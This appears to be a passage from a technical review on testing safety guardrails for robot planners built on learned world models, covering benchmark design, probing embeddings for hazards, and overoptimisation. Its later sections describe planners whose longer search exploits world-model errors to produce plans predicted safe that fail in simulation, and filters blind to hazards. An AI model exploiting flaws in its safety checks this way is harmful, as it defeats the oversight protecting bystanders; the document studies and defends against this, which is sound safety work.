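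Each setting has 96 scenarios, 48 for parking forwards and 48 for reversing, with vehicles parked on the left, right or both sides of the target space. The agent starts 6.8 to 11.8 metres from its goal and has to make one or more large turns.

An episode counts as unsafe if the vehicle hits something, leaves the permitted area or, when it has a trailer, jackknifes (the trailer folds too far towards the tractor). An episode without a violation is a success if the vehicle ends within 0.8 metres and 15 degrees of its target, and a "safe failure" otherwise. Counting safe failures separately reveals agents that stay safe only by not moving. The training data, about 12,400 to 13,000 episodes per setting, also record the smallest distance to an obstacle, which distinguishes near misses from episodes where the vehicle stayed well clear.

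The design is close to what a guardrail test needs, but it has gaps. The parked vehicles never move, so the benchmark cannot test whether the agent would avoid a pedestrian. The planner also receives the current angle between tractor and trailer as a number. Kim and colleagues justify this by noting that a cheap sensor could measure the angle, but the jackknife label therefore mainly tests whether the model predicts the angle correctly and hardly tests whether the encoder can detect it.

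The photorealistic lot does not isolate the effect of realism either, because it is smaller than the drawn one and requires different manoeuvres. JEPA-Shield parked more reliably there. To measure realism alone, the team would have to render the same lot and scenarios in both styles. Similarly, planners that aimed at a goal image faced goals at about 1, 2.4 and 4 metres, but each distance used different recordings, so these tests do not isolate the effect of distance. Success in them also depended on the distance between embeddings, so only the violations came from ground truth.

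Three patterns of neighbouring vehicles and two directions make six combinations, so an even split would give each one 16 scenarios. If a guardrail failed only when reversing between two parked cars, only 16 runs would test for that failure. Even if all 16 finished without a violation, the violation rate for that combination could plausibly be as high as 17%.

### How a testbed can mislead

The same event can have different labels in closely related tasks. In one Safety-Gymnasium task, touching a vase isn't a violation, but in the harder version it is. A team that reuses its violation counter without checking would get the wrong violation rate. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, episodes end at the first violation, so a careless agent has shorter episodes, and a per-step rate has to use the number of steps it actually took. Before the real test,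 the team should run scripted plans that deliberately break each limit and others that narrowly avoid breaking it, and check that the counter counts only the violations.

The public Push-T data contain 185 demonstrations, each in 101 versions with slightly different noise, so a random split would put near-copies of the same demonstration into both the training and test sets. Jia and colleagues avoided this by keeping all versions of a demonstration together. For their main test they used the 96 official evaluation episodes. These come from only 21 trajectories, which neither model had seen, so they do not count as 96 independent trials. Familiar scenes can greatly affect results. In VParkBench, a large pretrained robot policy parked the car in every replayed training episode but in only 15.6% of new scenarios. Generating new layouts after training excludes exact copies, though an encoder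 trained on internet video may still have seen something similar.

**Goals that the planner cannot reach.** Metaworld's official protocol puts the goal 100 steps away, while the planner looks only 30 simulator steps ahead. Jia and colleagues point out that no plan can then reach the goal, so the cost does little to distinguish better plans from worse ones. They replaced these tasks with shorter ones taken from demonstrations. When the goal is out of reach, a low violation rate might only mean that the agent never got near the limit.

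A goal beyond the planning horizon is not always a problem. At top speed, a vehicle in VParkBench would need 4.5 to 7.9 seconds to cover the initial distance in a straight line, and JEPA-Shield plans only 4.8 seconds ahead with the trailer. JEPA-Shield's task cost measures position and heading directly, which probably explains why partial progress still guides the planner.

Some simulated tasks can be solved without any action. In RoboCasa, Jia and colleagues built 90 short tasks from demonstrations of picking up a bottle. An arm that stood still solved 69 of them, while the two JEPA planners solved 75 and 80. Only nine tasks required the object to move by more than a centimetre. A guardrail that froze the arm would have scored 77% on these tasks with no violations. Running a "do nothing" plan first identifies these tasks, so the team can report results separately for the 21 that require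 movement.

**Faulty models.** A test can also use a defective checkpoint. Terver and colleagues found a bug in the training code of V-JEPA 2-AC that affected its two-step predictions. The public model planned much worse than the version they retrained after fixing the bug, yet images decoded from the two models' predictions looked very similar. A team using the public model could blame the guardrail for violations the bug caused.

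### From the simulator to a robot

Models trained on real robots can misinterpret a simulator's commands. *Library of Hands* (2026) tested three Droid-trained models in RoboCasa and found that they interpreted directions as if the axes were rotated by 22 to 39 degrees. A rotation this large makes a planned 10 cm movement end 4 to 7 cm from where the model predicts. If the gripper then hits an obstacle, the guardrail may have worked correctly but relied on a wrong prediction, and that error would not occur on the original robot. The team should measure and correct the rotation before counting violations.

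A simulator can also miss contact that would happen on a real robot. A model trained on simulated data learns the simulator's flaws along with its physics. If a thin cable can slip through the gripper between two physics steps, the planner may come to rely on this, and the simulator will record no contact. On a real robot, the same plan would snag the cable.

A simulator can also pause while the planner searches, but real people keep moving. The planner in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* needed 1.2 seconds per decision, during which a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 60 cm. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds. Larger search budgets lengthen the delay, so a robot could cause more violations with a larger budget even if its planner never exploited an error in the world model. Running the same budgets in a simulator, once with time paused during the search and once with time running,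 would separate the effect of delay from the effect of exploited model errors.

A real-robot run therefore needs its own source of ground truth, such as a padded dummy hand with contact sensors and a camera the agent cannot access. People who review the footage should not know which guardrail was active. If the team fine-tunes the model on the new arm, as *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* did with 200 recordings, it should repeat the simulator tests with the tuned model, because the earlier tests used the model before tuning.

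The team cannot repeat 115,200 runs on the robot, but it can check the simulator's labels on a sample. It could take plans that the planner chose under heavy search, execute each one in the simulator and on the robot with the dummy hand in the same place, and compare the recorded contacts. Suppose the simulator labels 100 of these plans as safe and the robot touches the dummy hand in none of them. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of such plans could still be unsafe on the robot, so a violation rate of 0.1% in the simulator would not justify claiming the same rate for the robot.

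## Checking that the embedding contains what the guardrail needs

If the encoder leaves a hand out of the embedding, the guardrail cost cannot respond to it, whatever the cost's weight or threshold. A team can test for such omissions before running a planner, because the check needs only recorded images, ground-truth labels and a few small classifiers.

### Why training may leave out a safety fact

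JEPA training rewards embeddings that are easy to predict, whether or not they contain anything relevant to safety. Sobal and colleagues gave an early example in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022). They trained JEPAs on a million short videos of a dot moving over a noisy background, then trained a linear probe to read the dot's position from the embedding. The probe found the dot when the noise changed in every frame but failed when the noise stayed fixed throughout each video.

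This happens because the encoder can minimize the training loss without encoding the dot. If it copies the fixed noise into the embedding, the next embedding equals the current one and the prediction error is zero. The noise differs between videos, so the embeddings also vary enough to satisfy the terms that prevent collapse. Sobal and colleagues called parts of a scene that barely change "slow features" and suspected that a model trained on dashcam video might encode clouds instead of traffic. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which a JEPA trained on the video game Pong retained information about the score and suppressed information about the ball.

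An embedding can also lose facts that change at random. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, put a small patch in the corner of each image. The patch switched at random and determined which action earned a reward. A probe on the JEPA's embedding read the patch correctly 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Enlarging the embedding from 16 to 1,024 numbers raised this only to 56%, while an encoder trained to reconstruct the image kept the patch perfectly. This result applies better to sudden events, such as a person stepping into view, than to a hand, which is more predictable because it is usually close to where it was a moment ago.

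Levy and colleagues show that whether an encoder keeps a fact depends on how much the fact helps predict other things, as well as on how predictable the fact itself is. A traffic light may change at random, but its colour helps predict whether a cyclist will stop, so an encoder that represents the cyclist benefits from representing the light too. In their experiments with artificial image sequences and embeddings of only three numbers, a random light became easier to decode as it became more useful for predicting the rest of the image. Space in the embedding was also limited, so when one pair of images became more predictable, the embedding kept less about another pair that had not changed. A model might therefore keep information about hands if its training videos show them moving cups, but drop it if they rarely affect anything.

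*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical result on the same problem. It concerns unstable modes, which are directions in which a small deviation grows until a controller corrects it, like the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart. For linear systems, the paper constructs an encoder that keeps only the stable part of the state. That part evolves independently of the unstable part, so the predictor makes no error, and rescaling gives the embedding the spread that the anti-collapse term requires. Both parts of the training loss therefore reach their minimum even though the embedding contains no information about the tilt. The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it always will.

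In simulation, a simple feedback controller that used the standard model's embedding never balanced the pole in ten trials. After the team also trained the model to reconstruct the actions between two embeddings, the controller succeeded every time. But CEM balanced the pole in all ten trials even with the standard model, so its embedding contained enough information for a planner that searches and replans. On a harder task, planning with the standard models moved a simulated two-legged walker less than 0.7 metres on average, compared with 9.15 metres with the additional training.

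Reconstructing actions makes the encoder keep information about the things the robot's actions can change, and a bystander's hand may not be one of them. In Pendharkar's test, a version of this remedy with randomly chosen actions left the probe at 52%.

Another remedy removes slow features by merging states that behave alike. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) added an encoder that does this to DINO-WM, which made planning more robust to changed backgrounds, with embeddings up to ten times smaller. The original similarity measure also compares rewards, but *JEPA-Bisim* leaves that part out because JEPAs train without rewards. As a result, a hot pan and a cold one that move in the same way could get nearly the same embedding.

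The usual checks for collapse will not reveal these omissions. Pendharkar's embeddings varied along about 40 dimensions but still did not encode the patch. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (Zhao, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) found that robot models could keep diverse embeddings across scenes while losing information about how each scene changes over time.

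### A test in four steps

1. **List the facts.** For each guardrail, the team writes down what the limit depends on, in terms the simulator can label, such as the distance from the gripper to the nearest hand or whether a glass is upright.
2. **Train probes on frozen embeddings.** The team trains a small classifier for each fact without changing the encoder, and tests it on new scenes. It should try both a linear probe and a small neural network, because a linear probe can miss information that a guardrail network could use.
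3. **Compare with ground truth.** The same kind of classifier receives the simulator's positions instead of the embedding. If it succeeds where the probe fails, the label is learnable and the embedding is the likely problem. If both fail, the labels or the classifier may be at fault.
4. **Repeat on predicted embeddings.** A guardrail cost reads the model's predictions, so the team has to test the probes on those too, at every horizon the planner uses.

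Speed limits need separate probes that read two embeddings, because one image may not show motion. Even two embeddings may not be enough. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026), probes on pairs of DINOv2 embeddings predicted the gripper's speed with a correlation of only 0.20.

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. If the hand is always on the left side of the table, a probe can predict contact from the arm's position alone. A classifier given only the robot's position reveals this shortcut, and moving the hand between scenes removes it. An untrained encoder is another useful control. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) studied JEPAs trained on fluid simulations and found that probes could read fluid quantities at least as well from two control encoders never trained on real physics. A good probe score therefore doesn't show that JEPA training captured the physics, or that more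 training would capture more of it.

For the fourth step, the team can first apply the existing probe to the predicted embeddings without retraining it. If its accuracy drops, the team trains a new probe on the predicted embeddings. If the new probe restores the accuracy, the predictor encodes the fact differently, and a guardrail trained on predicted embeddings could still use it. If the new probe also fails, the prediction has probably lost the fact.

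### Dangers that the camera does not show

An embedding cannot contain information that the camera did not record. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) distinguishes two forms of this problem. In an estimation gap, the observations do not reveal whether the robot is currently breaking a safety limit. For example, a colour image doesn't show a pan's temperature. In a prediction gap, the violation is visible once it happens, but the observations give too little warning. For example, a camera image shows rice after it spills, but doesn't show beforehand whether an opaque bottle is full.

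In one experiment, a real Franka arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax was not to exceed 72°C. One world model received colour images and another received both colour and infrared. Each had a safety filter that was supposed to take over from the normal controller when it predicted a violation, and lift the pan before the wax got too hot. The filter with infrared lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, and the colour-only filter failed in 17. These world models were trained to reconstruct images, so the problem is not specific to JEPAs.

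In the second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The world models followed the design of DINO-WM, and one of them also received readings from a touch sensor on the gripper. The team let the arm spill from a full bottle 50 times with the filter switched off. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, the colour-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20%. This happened once with the model that also used touch.

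**Measuring the gaps.** To detect an estimation gap, Kim and colleagues estimate how much an observation $X$ reduces the uncertainty about the safety label $Y$. This quantity is the mutual information,

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty (entropy) of the label before anyone looks at the observation and $H(Y\mid X)$ is what remains afterwards. Dividing by $H(Y)$ gives a score from 0, for an observation that reveals nothing about safety, to 1, for one that settles the question. The conditional uncertainty is hard to compute, so they train a linear probe and use its average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy. This error cannot be lower than $H(Y\mid X)$, so the method gives a lower bound on the information.

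In the wax task, the probe scored 0.22 with colour images and 0.80 with infrared images. The gap looked much smaller in terms of accuracy, which was 87% and 97%. Accuracy is misleading when most moments are safe. If 10% are unsafe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time without detecting any unsafe moments. The wax scores are rough, though, because the team evaluated the probe on a tenth of only 40 recordings.

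In the rice task, colour images scored 0.96 because they clearly show a spill that has already happened. The score does not measure prediction, so the team also gave each model three frames, had it predict 16 steps and compared the predicted safety labels with the real outcomes. The two rice models were correct 98.2% and 98.5% of the time, but when they disagreed, the model with touch was right in about three quarters of cases. A guardrail test should therefore report errors separately for the moments just before a violation, since long stretches of easy, safe motion can hide them.

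An example in the paper's appendix shows how badly a filter can behave when its input lacks relevant information. A simulated vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The filter that used only colour images learned to keep the vehicle in the hot zone, where it overheated with no visible sign.

The most direct remedy is to give the robot the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues also tried using the infrared camera only during training, when the model received colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although the colour images contained little information about the current temperature, with a score of 0.15. It usually lifted the pan earlier than necessary, and at much more variable temperatures than the filter with a working infrared camera. The model had apparently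 learned that lifting prevents overheating, but not how to tell how hot the wax was. This may be enough for a filter that only needs to choose a safe action, but a guardrail cost that depends on the exact temperature would still be unreliable.

A new sensor can also displace other information. The competition that Levy and colleagues observed suggests that, in a small embedding, an unrelated but very predictable signal could crowd out a fact the encoder previously kept. After adding a sensor, the team should rerun all its probes, not just the one for the new fact.

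For the rice task, the team instead made the filter more cautious by setting each threshold with conformal calibration, which uses held-out unsafe examples to limit how often the filter accepts an unsafe action. After calibration, the colour-only filter intervened at a predicted spill probability of 2%, and the filter with touch at 24%. With a full bottle, both let the arm pour in 7 of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the colour-only filter allowed it in 18% of trials and the filter with touch in 60%. A more cautious threshold can make up for worse predictions, but the robot then refuses many harmless actions.

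### Two states that share an embedding

Sometimes an image clearly shows a hazard, but the encoder leaves it out of the embedding. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures the effect of this omission. Suppose two states have the same embedding, and the same action is safe in one and dangerous in the other. Any filter that uses only the embedding and the action must classify both cases the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. A better classifier cannot help, but a second encoder can if the image shows the difference between the states.

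Two recorded embeddings are almost never exactly equal, so Mootz and colleagues group similar embeddings and similar actions into cells. Each recorded transition, meaning a state, an action and its outcome, falls into one cell. A hazard is a transition with an unsafe outcome. They define the overlap as

$$D_0 = \frac{\text{safe transitions in cells that also contain a hazard}}{\text{all safe transitions}} .$$

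The overlap, which is the share of safe transitions that lie in cells containing a recorded hazard, is provably the smallest share a filter can reject if it accepts or rejects each cell as a whole and accepts no recorded hazard. Such a filter must reject every cell that contains a recorded hazard, along with all the safe transitions in that cell. A filter that rejects only those cells reaches the minimum.

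For example, if 100 of 1,000 safe transitions share cells with hazards, a filter that must catch every recorded hazard has to refuse at least 10% of safe transitions. Suppose those 100 transitions lie in two cells, one with 60 safe transitions and one hazard, the other with 40 safe transitions and five hazards. A filter allowed to miss one hazard can accept the first cell, which lowers the minimum from 10% to 4%. The calculation covers only recorded transitions, and the cells that hold the other 900 safe transitions may contain unrecorded hazards.

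The overlap also depends on cell size, ranging from 100% when one cell holds every transition to zero when each transition has its own cell. It is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but not as an absolute safety score.

Mootz and colleagues compared three filter designs that use safety labels in different ways. They tested them in a simulated maze, where a CEM planner steers a ball to a goal and a block is placed at a random position in each episode. The encoders receive the camera image, which shows the block, and the ball's position and speed readings, which don't include it. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

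The first design trains a classifier on the planner's existing embedding. The second adds the safety labels to the world model's training, and the third trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. For each design, the team calibrated the filter to accept about 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and a hazard in the other.

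| | Planner's embedding | Labels added to world-model training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs judged correctly | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Hazards caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner's embedding contained almost no information about the block. The embeddings of the two scenes in a pair typically differed by about a hundred-thousandth of the normal distance between scenes, and the filter gave the same verdict for both scenes in every pair. The team had trained this world model with the action-reconstruction remedy of Toso, LeCun and colleagues, which preserves information about what the ball's actions can change. The ball cannot move the block, so the remedy did little to keep the block in the embedding.

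All three filters accepted close to 2% of hazards overall, but the first accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. An average over all hazards can look acceptable even when a filter performs much worse on one kind, so a team should report a separate rate for each fact on its list.

Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. The filter with the separate encoder lowered these shares to 6% and 1%. The other two filters lowered the share of wall hits further, to at most 1%, but they often blocked the ball's progress. When the goal was reachable, 61% and 68% of their episodes ended with the ball neither hitting anything nor reaching the goal.

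The deployed filters can give different verdicts within a cell because their classifiers can separate the transitions in it. This is why the first filter refused 30% of safe actions although its overlap was above 95%. Small differences in overlap were also a poor predictor of refusals, since the first two designs ranked in the opposite order from the one their overlap predicted.

Surprisingly, the same small classifier refused more safe actions when it received the exact positions of the ball and the block (26%) than when it used the separate encoder (16%). A classifier that receives ground truth still has to learn how those positions relate to danger, so its score is a useful reference but not an upper limit on how well a classifier can do.

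These results come from one maze and one world model. The separate encoder was also trained on labels for the same kinds of hazard that appeared in the test, and it might drop a hazard that nobody had labelled. An encoder may not need many labels, at least in simple cases. In Pendharkar's experiment, attaching reward labels to 2% of the training transitions raised the probe's accuracy on the random patch from about 51% to 77%. This shows that the encoder had started to keep information about the patch, but a guardrail would need a much lower error rate.

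### What probes of V-JEPA 2 have found

Force and contact are the only safety-relevant facts for which published probes of the V-JEPA 2 family provide fairly direct evidence. Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026, *Can Visual World Models See Force?*) tested at least 13 frozen models, including V-JEPA 2.1, a successor to V-JEPA 2. They trained a linear probe on videos with synchronised force measurements and counted a force of 2 newtons or more as contact.

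On a large set of robot recordings, the probe on V-JEPA 2.1 scored a random moment with contact higher than a random moment without contact 75.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. A baseline based only on which task the robot was performing reached 67.8%, so the video improved contact detection only modestly.

The probe was much worse at estimating the strength of the force. It explained 13% of the variation in contact force on the robot recordings. On a smaller dataset, it explained 17% with video from the gripper's camera, but did worse than always guessing the average with video from the person's viewpoint. V-JEPA 2.1 was still the best of the tested models at estimating force. For the strongest tenth of forces in the robot recordings, the probe's average error was 9.6 newtons. This is too inaccurate for a guardrail such as "never press on a person with more than 10 newtons".

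The encoder also processed each clip of about eight seconds as a whole, so its embedding of a given moment could use later frames. A working robot does not have those frames, and planning requires estimating the force of a contact that has not happened yet. Tristram and colleagues did not probe predicted embeddings. They did find that fine-tuning the encoder on force labels was a partial remedy, raising the explained variation on the robot recordings from 10% to 23% at the encoder's last layer. Training on robot data without force labels did not reliably help the other models they examined.

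Some of an object's properties are invisible until the robot touches it. *IMPULSE* (2026) studied pushing with V-JEPA 2's frozen embeddings and blocks that looked identical but differed in friction, elasticity and mass distribution. The system used eight numbers to summarise how a block had responded to earlier contact, and gave them to the predictor. This improved predictions later in a push but not at the moment of contact, which may already violate the guardrail if the object is fragile.

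No published probe appears to test whether V-JEPA 2 or its successors encode people's hands, transparent objects, or small and fragile objects in a form that a guardrail could use. Probes of related models usually test for the gripper's position, its rotation or the robot's joint angles. These matter for completing tasks, but finding them in an embedding is little evidence that it also represents a glass at the edge of the table.

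Small objects are worth checking first. If the camera's view is 80 cm wide, each cell of V-JEPA 2-AC's 16-by-16 grid covers about 5 cm, so a fingertip fills only part of one. The cell's numbers could still encode the fingertip, but nobody has shown that they do.

Scene pairs like those in the maze experiment would suit this test. A team could render the same table with a hand in two positions, so that a planned movement would hit the hand in one scene and miss it in the other, and do the same with a wine glass. It would compare the frozen embeddings of each pair, train probes on other scenes, and then repeat the comparison on the predictor's output. If the probes classified 300 varied pairs correctly for each object, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three.

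## Measuring whether longer search makes plans worse

Even if the embedding contains every fact a guardrail needs, the planner can still choose a plan whose outcome the model predicts wrongly. Critics expect this to happen more often the longer the planner searches. A team can test this prediction without a guardrail by raising the search budget and checking in a simulator whether the chosen plans get better.

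### The optimizer's curse

The plan with the lowest predicted cost tends to be one whose cost the model underestimates. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It affects unbiased models too, because errors that average zero over all the plans can still make the chosen plan look better than it is.

Jia and colleagues give an approximate size for the effect. Suppose $N$ plans have nearly the same true cost, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The winning plan then looks cheaper than it is by about

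$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N} .$$

The formula gives $4.27\sigma$ for 9,000 plans, the usual CEM budget in the studies below, and $4.58\sigma$ for 36,000. These values are slightly too high (the exact averages are about $3.8\sigma$ and $4.2\sigma$), but either way, searching four times as many plans adds only about $0.3\sigma$ of false optimism.

The curse makes the winner disappointing, but it doesn't by itself make a longer search harmful. Suppose the true costs also follow a bell curve, with standard deviation $\tau$, and are independent of the errors. On average, a share

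$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

of any advantage in predicted cost is then real. If $\tau$ equals $\sigma$, a plan that looks four units cheaper than average really is about two units cheaper. As the planner compares more plans, the winner's true cost keeps falling, only more slowly than its predicted cost. For the true cost to rise, the model must be much more wrong about some kinds of plan than about others, and the search must find those plans.

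CEM can find them because it draws each round of samples around the previous round's best plans. In the last rounds, the candidates are nearly alike, and an error they all share cannot change which one CEM picks, so CEM can be less optimistic than the formula suggests. But it can also move, round by round, towards plans that random sampling would almost never produce, where the model's errors may be far larger than $\sigma$. Jia and colleagues derived their results for a fixed set of candidates, so for CEM they treat those results as predictions to test.

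The choice of which plan to execute also matters. CEM executes the average of its best candidates, while a planner called NG executes the single candidate with the lowest predicted cost. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran both on 24 Push-T tasks, with the same model and method of building candidates. CEM solved 21 tasks, and its plans had a median predicted cost of 0.075 and a median true cost of 0.081. NG solved six, and its plans had a predicted cost of 0.132 and a true cost of 0.535. About 35% of the movements in NG's plans were outside the range of the training data, compared with under 1% for CEM. The two planners also use different search algorithms, so averaging may not explain the whole difference.

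### Executing the plan after every iteration

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a similar problem in language models. They optimised a language model's answers against a learned reward model, and scored the same answers with a larger model that stood in for human judgement. As optimisation continued, the reward model's score kept rising, while the larger model's score rose and then fell. This problem is called overoptimisation, and in a planner it begins when further search lowers the predicted cost but raises the true cost.

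A simulator can supply a planner's true cost directly, so no stand-in is necessary. The test has five steps.

1. Fix the world model, the task cost and a set of problems, each with a start state and a goal.
2. Run the planner on each problem and save the plan it would return after every iteration.
3. Restore the start state and execute each saved plan to the end, without replanning.
4. Record the predicted cost, the true cost and whether the plan reached the goal. The true cost here is the same distance to the goal, computed on the image that the simulator actually reaches.
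5. Plot both costs against the number of iterations.

A single long run is enough to plot cost against the number of search iterations, because the plan saved after iteration 10 is the plan that a ten-iteration search would have returned. While the predicted and true costs both fall, more search is still improving the plans. If the predicted cost keeps falling but the true cost starts to rise, the planner has begun to overoptimize.

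The test leaves out replanning, which would let an agent recover from a bad plan and still succeed. Replanning can't undo a collision, so the outcome of a single search is closer to what matters for a guardrail.

### Solutions that a longer search lost

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran this test on released models. They call a plan adversarial when the model predicts that it will succeed but it fails in the simulator. The term comes from image recognition, where someone can alter an image until a classifier labels it a cat with high confidence, even though no person would see a cat in it.

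The clearest result is for DINO-WM on Wall, a task where the agent must pass through a door to reach a goal in the next room. CEM sampled 300 plans per iteration on each of 148 problems. Its success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 iterations, but the true cost rose from iteration 11 on. In one example, the model predicted that the final plan would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended on the wrong side of the wall.

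The optimizer's curse with independent errors cannot explain a drop this large. Going from 11 iterations to 30 raises the number of plans scored from 3,300 to 9,000, which would increase the false optimism by only about 6%. The search must have reached plans that the model gets unusually wrong, as the critics' argument requires.

LeWorldModel showed a milder version of the same pattern. Success fell from 0.68 to 0.64 on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 on TwoRoom, another task with a door. On all three tasks, the predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 during the search.

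To compare planners, Tian and colleagues take the problems that the plan from at least one iteration solved and measure the share that the final plan fails. They call this share the adversarial rate. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plan failed 64 of them, a rate of 52%. They measured the rate for 13 combinations of model, task and planner. The planners were CEM and MPPI. MPPI averages all its samples, giving more weight to those with better scores. JEPA-WM in the table is the model that Terver and colleagues released.

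| Task | Model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Solved problems lost by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | CEM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | LeWorldModel | CEM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel | CEM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | CEM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
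| Push-T | LeWorldModel | CEM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | CEM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| Push-T | JEPA-WM | CEM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | CEM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the seven planners with rates of 14% to 68% need repair and that the other six, at 8% or less, are sound. The extremes clearly differ, but the boundary between the two groups is less certain. The true rate could plausibly be 9% to 22% for 15 losses in 104 problems (14%) and 5% to 13% for 15 losses in 178 (8%), so the ranges overlap.

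The rate also counts losses without subtracting gains. A plan that ends close to the success threshold can switch between success and failure from one iteration to the next by luck, and every such problem that ends in failure raises the rate. The net fall in solved problems from the best iteration to the last is a stricter measure. It is about 25 problems out of 148 on Wall, but only about nine out of 200 on Cube and seven on TwoRoom. Longer search clearly made plans worse on Wall, but the evidence from CEM's success rates is much weaker on the other two tasks.

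A team can raise the search budget by running more iterations or by sampling more plans in each one, and these have different effects. On Wall, doubling the iterations lowered success from 0.39 to 0.28, with 18,000 plans scored in total. Tripling the samples per iteration raised success to 0.45, with 27,000 plans scored. A tester should vary iterations and samples separately, because a plot of success against the total number of plans would mix the two effects.

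### Why the model gives so little warning

If adversarial plans looked unusual, the planner could reject them. Tian and colleagues tested several warning scores on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier iteration. For each score, they measured how often a failed plan was rated more suspicious than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 51% | 55% |
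| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 47% | 46% |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 56% | 63% |
| Best score based on the planned actions | 63% | 56% |

The predicted states give so little warning because the planner selects plans whose predicted end state looks like the goal, which is an ordinary image. On Wall, all but one of the adversarial plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real frame would be. A guardrail that checks whether predicted states look familiar would have passed nearly all of these plans.

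Clipping every action to the range of the training data reduced the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37%. The rate on Cube stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the actions were outside that range. The model was wrong about particular combinations of actions within the range. The 13 cm cap on movements in V-JEPA 2-AC also limits actions, so it would probably still allow such combinations.

### The mislabelled Wall data

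Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored position labels change by only one. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, noticed the same mismatch. DINO-WM receives both images and positions, so it learned both rules. It therefore predicts that an action changes the agent's position by half the true distance, and CEM found plans with oversized actions that exploit this error.

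Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised success from 0.39 to 0.82 and lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. To check whether the correction caused the improvement, the team repeated the fine-tuning with the original labels on 50 problems. Success reached only 0.42, compared with 0.84 with the corrected labels on the same problems.

The most striking overoptimization curve for these models therefore depends on a repairable defect. This supports LeCun's view that designers can find and fix failures in a sandbox. It also supports part of the critics' case, because the search found the faulty model's error even though the model's validation loss was normal. A robot's training data could contain a similar error, such as one caused by a miscalibrated camera, that standard checks don't reveal.

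The label error may also have contributed to the two JEPA-WM results on Wall, although Tian and colleagues traced it only for DINO-WM. It cannot explain the rates of 16% to 47% on Cube and Reacher, which use different data.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

Tian and colleagues also found a way to repair the planner without correcting the labels. The model predicts the states that a plan's actions would produce. A second, small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates which action would lead from one to the other. If that estimate disagrees with the planned action, the prediction is suspect. The team calls this the round-trip check, because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

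These models predict one state for every block of five actions, and many different blocks connect the same two states. Two small steps followed by a large one can end in the same place as three medium ones. The network therefore estimates only the sum of the five actions. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in that sum, while a network trained to recover the individual actions did no better than always guessing their average. For a plan with $H$ blocks, the mismatch is

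$$r(a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl\lVert g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

where $g$ is the small network, $\hat z_t$ and $\hat z_{t+1}$ are consecutive predicted embeddings and $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the planned actions in block $t$. The planner then minimises

$$\hat C(a)+\lambda\, r(a) ,$$

with $\hat C$ the usual predicted cost. The weight $\lambda$ adjusts in each iteration so that the mismatch keeps a fixed influence on the ranking, whatever its units.

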